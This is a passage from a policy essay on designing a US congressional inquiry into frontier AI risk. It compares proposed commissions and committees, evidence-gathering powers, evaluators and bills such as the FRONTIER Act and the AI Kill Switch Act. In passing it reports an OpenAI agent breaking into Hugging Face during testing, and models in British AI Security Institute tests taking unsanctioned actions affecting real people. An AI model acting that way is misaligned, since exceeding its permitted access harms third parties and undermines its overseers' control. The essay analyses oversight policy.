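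Automated AI research is the main reason to doubt this reassuring argument. If AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, the doubling time might shrink. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but says people understand less well how much this would speed up AI or what risks it would pose. A laboratory's own staff might also become unable to explain its models to inspectors. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, says oversight is already getting harder as models become more powerful. An inquiry should therefore start with automated research and leave slower-moving subjects, such as training for workers, until later.

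### Evidence inside the laboratories

AI companies hold much of the evidence an inquiry would need, including test results for unreleased models and records of what their agents have done. An American bill is an example of what can go wrong when legislators know only what is public. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

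According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, which had just alarmed Congress, because the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An inquiry that had questioned OpenAI's engineers would have been more likely to notice this gap.

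The obvious remedy is the power to compel evidence. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027. A subpoena can obtain an internal test report, but only if someone ran the test. Investigators also have to know roughly what to ask for, and a company can fight the demand in court for longer than a short inquiry lasts. A commission of outsiders might not have subpoena power, and Baird does not mention such a power.

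Committees that want to assign blame may also make policy work harder. Many of the statements that Hendrix and Jackson collect are promises to investigate particular companies. An executive who expects to be accused will answer a general question about safety through a lawyer. A policy inquiry would probably learn more if its members kept their work separate from those investigations and promised not to pass on what companies volunteered.

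Closed sessions can help with evidence that a company has good reason to keep private, such as an unrepaired security weakness or a test question that would be useless once published. But outsiders can't check what the witnesses said, and even insiders argue over who may attend. When congressional investigators interviewed Nvidia's chief executive about chip exports in December 2026, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, complained that the chair had kept the committee out of the interviews. An AI inquiry could reduce these problems by admitting members from both parties and publishing a summary of each session. Someone other than the company should decide what to leave out.

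Embedded evaluators could see what documents don't show, such as whether managers overrule a safety team when a launch is late. Baird wants Congress to require them now rather than wait for her commission. Senators negotiating a separate bill in September considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump that month also mentioned outside auditors, but it was voluntary.

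An evaluator still depends on the company for computer accounts and explanations, and someone who works beside the same engineers for a year may start to see things their way. Regular rotation would help with that, but evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the laboratory worked. Confidentiality is a bigger problem for an inquiry, because an evaluator who has signed an agreement not to discuss what she sees can't tell the commissioners about it. Any law requiring evaluators should allow them to testify to an official inquiry, in private if necessary.

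Former employees can fill some of the gaps. In September a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly about AI's risks. Sam Silverman, a communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. One person's account covers only one company and may be out of date, but commissioners can use it to decide which documents to request. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers went to a House committee in May 2025, and the committee had not acted on it by late November 2026.

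### Companies beyond an inquiry's reach

Even an inquiry with strong powers can't compel a company that has no office or staff in its country. Australia has this problem with nearly every leading laboratory, while the United States has it mainly with Chinese ones.

A government can make cooperation a condition of doing business. Australia plans to do this by imposing duties on any frontier AI company that wants to operate there. The approach works best for a large market, because a company might leave a small one. It also can't exclude a model that people have already downloaded. And the condition has to be law before it can help an inquiry, but the inquiry usually comes first.

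Shared work among national AI institutes is a more promising source of evidence because it needs no new law in the country holding the inquiry. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján asked Senate leaders for a select committee devoted solely to AI. He supported the request by citing tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Senate could use those findings without repeating the tests.

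But the institutes can share only what companies let them see and publish, and they have little legal protection themselves. Congress has never formally authorised the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (originally the AI Safety Institute). A draft House bill would do so and give it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Until Congress passes something like this, a commerce secretary who disliked the centre's results could reorganise it, and institutes abroad that relied on its access would lose that access too.

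The same draft excludes China from the coalition of governments it would set up to develop AI standards. Baird instead wants her commission to consider agreements with China, which she says has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on how to measure safety. This could give both countries comparable tests, but an American inquiry still could not check whether a Chinese company had reported its results honestly.

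### Advisers with industry ties

The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports. He is right that companies know more about their models, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept, and companies have a financial interest in the answer.

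An inquiry can't avoid industry experts altogether, since most people who have built a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies. Google, IBM and Workday support the Warner–Rounds bill, and Baird would include AI developers among her commissioners. Declaring a financial interest doesn't remove its effect, so it would be better to hear from developers as witnesses and give the votes to other people. Commissioners could still ask them anything, and the companies would be less able to weaken a recommendation in private. However, companies might resist the result more strongly than if they had helped to write it.

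Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders in Congress not to let allies of large technology companies chair the committees that handle AI. One of their conditions, that chairs refuse money from industry-funded campaign groups, is reasonable. But they also want chairs who have already committed to binding rules and to keeping state laws. That may be a good way to get the laws these groups want, but choosing the head of an inquiry this way would settle the main questions before anyone had heard the evidence.

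Congress could also hire its own experts. From 1972 to 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied new technologies for legislators. Newt Gingrich's Republicans closed it, and Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding it. Permanent staff could interpret a company's test report without the company's help. But AI companies can pay far more than Congress, and recruiting staff would take longer than most of the proposed inquiries, so a new office would help later inquiries more than these.

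### The American proposals

Several Americans have proposed bodies to deal with AI, though their subjects and members differ.

The Warner–Rounds bill, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, dates from March 2026 and is mostly about jobs. Its commission would have ten members of Congress, who would appoint others from congressional committees, along with experts from outside government in AI, education, retraining and taxation. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would sit without a vote. Within seven months of the bill becoming law, the commission would report on how AI was likely to change work. Six months later, it would make legislative recommendations on subjects including energy supply, manufacturing and the government's own use of AI.

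The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would each choose three of the ten legislators, and each chamber's minority leader would choose two. When Warner and Rounds introduced the bill, this would have given Republicans six seats and Democrats four. From January it would give Democrats six and Republicans four. An AI commission would probably do better with an even split, like the 9/11 Commission's, because a majority that changes with each election gives the minority party a reason to wait for the next one.

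Baird's proposal, of October 2026, deals more directly with catastrophic risk. Her "public-private AI Commission" would include congressional leaders, former officials, representatives of companies and the public interest, and independent experts. She wants them to answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it have or urgently need?
- What responsibilities should developers and users of AI have, and how should the government enforce them?
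- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent?

These questions are about how strict the rules should be, not whether there should be any, because Baird thinks the industry's own warnings have settled that. This makes her commission narrower and quicker, though people who still doubt that rules are needed may not accept its report.

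She cites the Aspin–Brown and 9/11 commissions as precedents, although Congress adopted only a weak version of what Aspin–Brown recommended. Her third, less well-known precedent is a task force on information and national security that the Markle Foundation, which she used to run, set up in April 2002. Within six months its members had written a plan for agencies to share intelligence more widely. By her account, agencies began to follow the plan at once, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its ideas. She has an obvious interest in that story, but it suggests that a private foundation can save time by starting research while politicians are still arguing about who should sit on the official inquiry. A foundation can't, however, compel companies to give it information.

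Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that has published a different plan. Its paper, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, proposes a committee drawn from both chambers. The paper's main concern is automated AI research, which the think tank considers urgent enough to require decisive action by Congress.

Congress normally creates a commission by statute, which the president can veto, but the two chambers can set up a joint committee by passing the same resolution, which does not need his signature. The committee's members could also write the bill themselves instead of relying on others to act on their report. But they would be less independent than outside commissioners because they would have to consider donors, elections and party leaders.

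| Proposal | Who would sit on it | Could the president block it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Rounds commission | Legislators and outside experts | Yes | Introduced in March, and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it |
| Baird's commission | Legislators, former officials, company and public-interest representatives, experts | Yes, if Congress used a statute | A published proposal |
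| Center for American Progress committee | Members of both chambers | No, if Congress used a resolution | A published proposal |
| Luján's select committee | Senators | No | Senate leaders had not decided |

The committee plans face more opposition inside Congress than from Trump. Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Democratic leader to create a select committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, who will chair the finance committee, wanted to see the details first, and that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Luján had tried to avoid that objection by saying his committee would coordinate the others rather than replace them.

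Chris Van Hollen, who was running against Chuck Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint committee. He also wanted to pass safety legislation and strengthen existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December, and he had not given his view of the idea (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a select panel, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their powers.

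### The case for passing a law first

People who want legislation now can point to how often Congress has studied AI. A bipartisan House task force began work in February 2024 and made 89 recommendations that December, according to AAU's *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research*. The Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) complained that the 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote, and called for decisive action instead of more analysis. A year after the report, House Democrats launched their own AI commission, which was to meet throughout 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). In November 2026 another group of House members formed an AI safety caucus.

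These efforts have been of some use. The task force's leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, went on to write several of the AI bills now before Congress, and their ten months on the subject probably improved those bills. The Center for AI Policy valued the work enough to argue, in *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force*, for making the task force permanent. But Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and one more study could give cautious politicians an excuse to wait.

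The main bill that Congress could pass instead is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. The duties would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies that only use other people's AI.

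In September, Representative Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Liccardo argues that Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for proof of harm. He also says that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, an inquiry would spend months establishing what both groups already accept.

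Political timing also favours a fast inquiry. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. That attention may not last, and an inquiry that reported in 2028 would do so in the middle of a presidential campaign.

Agreement on audits in general can hide disagreement about what a law should require. The Senate negotiators wanted companies to take "reasonable" precautions, but Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. The disagreement over state laws is sharper. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on incident reports, audits and openness about risk, so it would displace much of California's SB 53. In November Trahan proposed to keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. She had published a summary but no new text by 26 November, and Obernolte had not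 agreed to the change. Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

The parties don't divide neatly on AI either. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans, who want to slow AI development and restrain large companies, and another of moderates from both parties, who want safeguards but also faster adoption. The centre openly prefers the moderates, and it belongs to a foundation that backs the Warner–Rounds bill. Still, its description shows that the label "bipartisan" reveals little about a bill's contents. An inquiry would have to include people from both alliances for its advice to survive a change in which one had more votes.

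Democrats will also need Republican help to pass anything lasting. They will have 56 senators, four short of the number needed to end debate on most bills, and will be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and neither an inquiry nor a vote he can veto will necessarily change his mind.

Legislation and an inquiry can be combined. Baird and Van Hollen both want some safeguards immediately and a longer process for the rest. The most sensible division is to legislate first for measures that produce evidence, such as incident reports, access for evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. An inquiry could then use that evidence to advise on harder questions, including who should be liable for an agent's actions and when the government may stop a release. A ban on state laws should wait, because it would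 end useful experiments before anyone had compared their results.

### Designing an inquiry for AI

Interim advice is the easiest way to speed up a long inquiry. The Warner–Rounds commission would report at seven months, but only on jobs and public education, so legislators would wait until month thirteen for proposals they could put into a bill. An AI inquiry would do better to send legislators draft clauses as its members agreed on them. If it sent a batch every four months, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would only double between batches, on the faster estimate.

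Early advice has its own risks. Commissioners who have recommended something in public will be reluctant to withdraw it when later witnesses give them reason to. A government may treat the interim advice as complete. It may also try to shape the advice, as the Australian prime minister's office seems to have done with the federal committee's letter in October. Commissioners can reduce these risks by limiting early advice to points they all accept and publishing the evidence with it.

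An inquiry also needs a successor that can revise its advice. Luján argues that task forces and working groups can teach legislators about AI but can't replace a standing institution. Britain's pollution commission showed the value of having members return to a subject, though governments closed both that commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. A successor is safer from closure if a statute creates it and members of both parties appoint its leaders. It should also have the power to see new evidence from companies, so that it doesn't have to rely on what they choose to publish.

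Rules that adjust to capability would reduce the need for new legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train and earned at least 500 million the year before. Those numbers are easy to check, but training costs change, and a model can be dangerous before it has earned anything. The FRONTIER Act's focus on what a system can do is closer to the concern. That approach requires good tests, though, and METR's ceiling shows that models can become too capable for a test to measure within months.

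The two approaches work better together. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models to examine, then test those models to decide which duties apply. Somebody would have to update both methods, and companies could lobby for a weaker rule each time. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would at least let outsiders see when that might have happened.

Some campaigners would rather stop development while the government catches up. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the group Irreplaceable, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and House Democrats would create a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban companies from training advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would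 cover models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that the new secretary would adjust the figure every year.

A pause would solve the timing problem for the companies it covered, because their models would stop improving while officials worked. It would not bind Chinese companies, and the ban on modifying covered systems might stop an American company from retraining a system to fix a safety fault, unless the law made an exception. The bill also ties the end of the pause to the department's readiness, so opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking the department's staff or budget, and a president who disliked it could rush out weak rules to end it. A fixed end date that Congress could extend by a vote would reduce both incentives.
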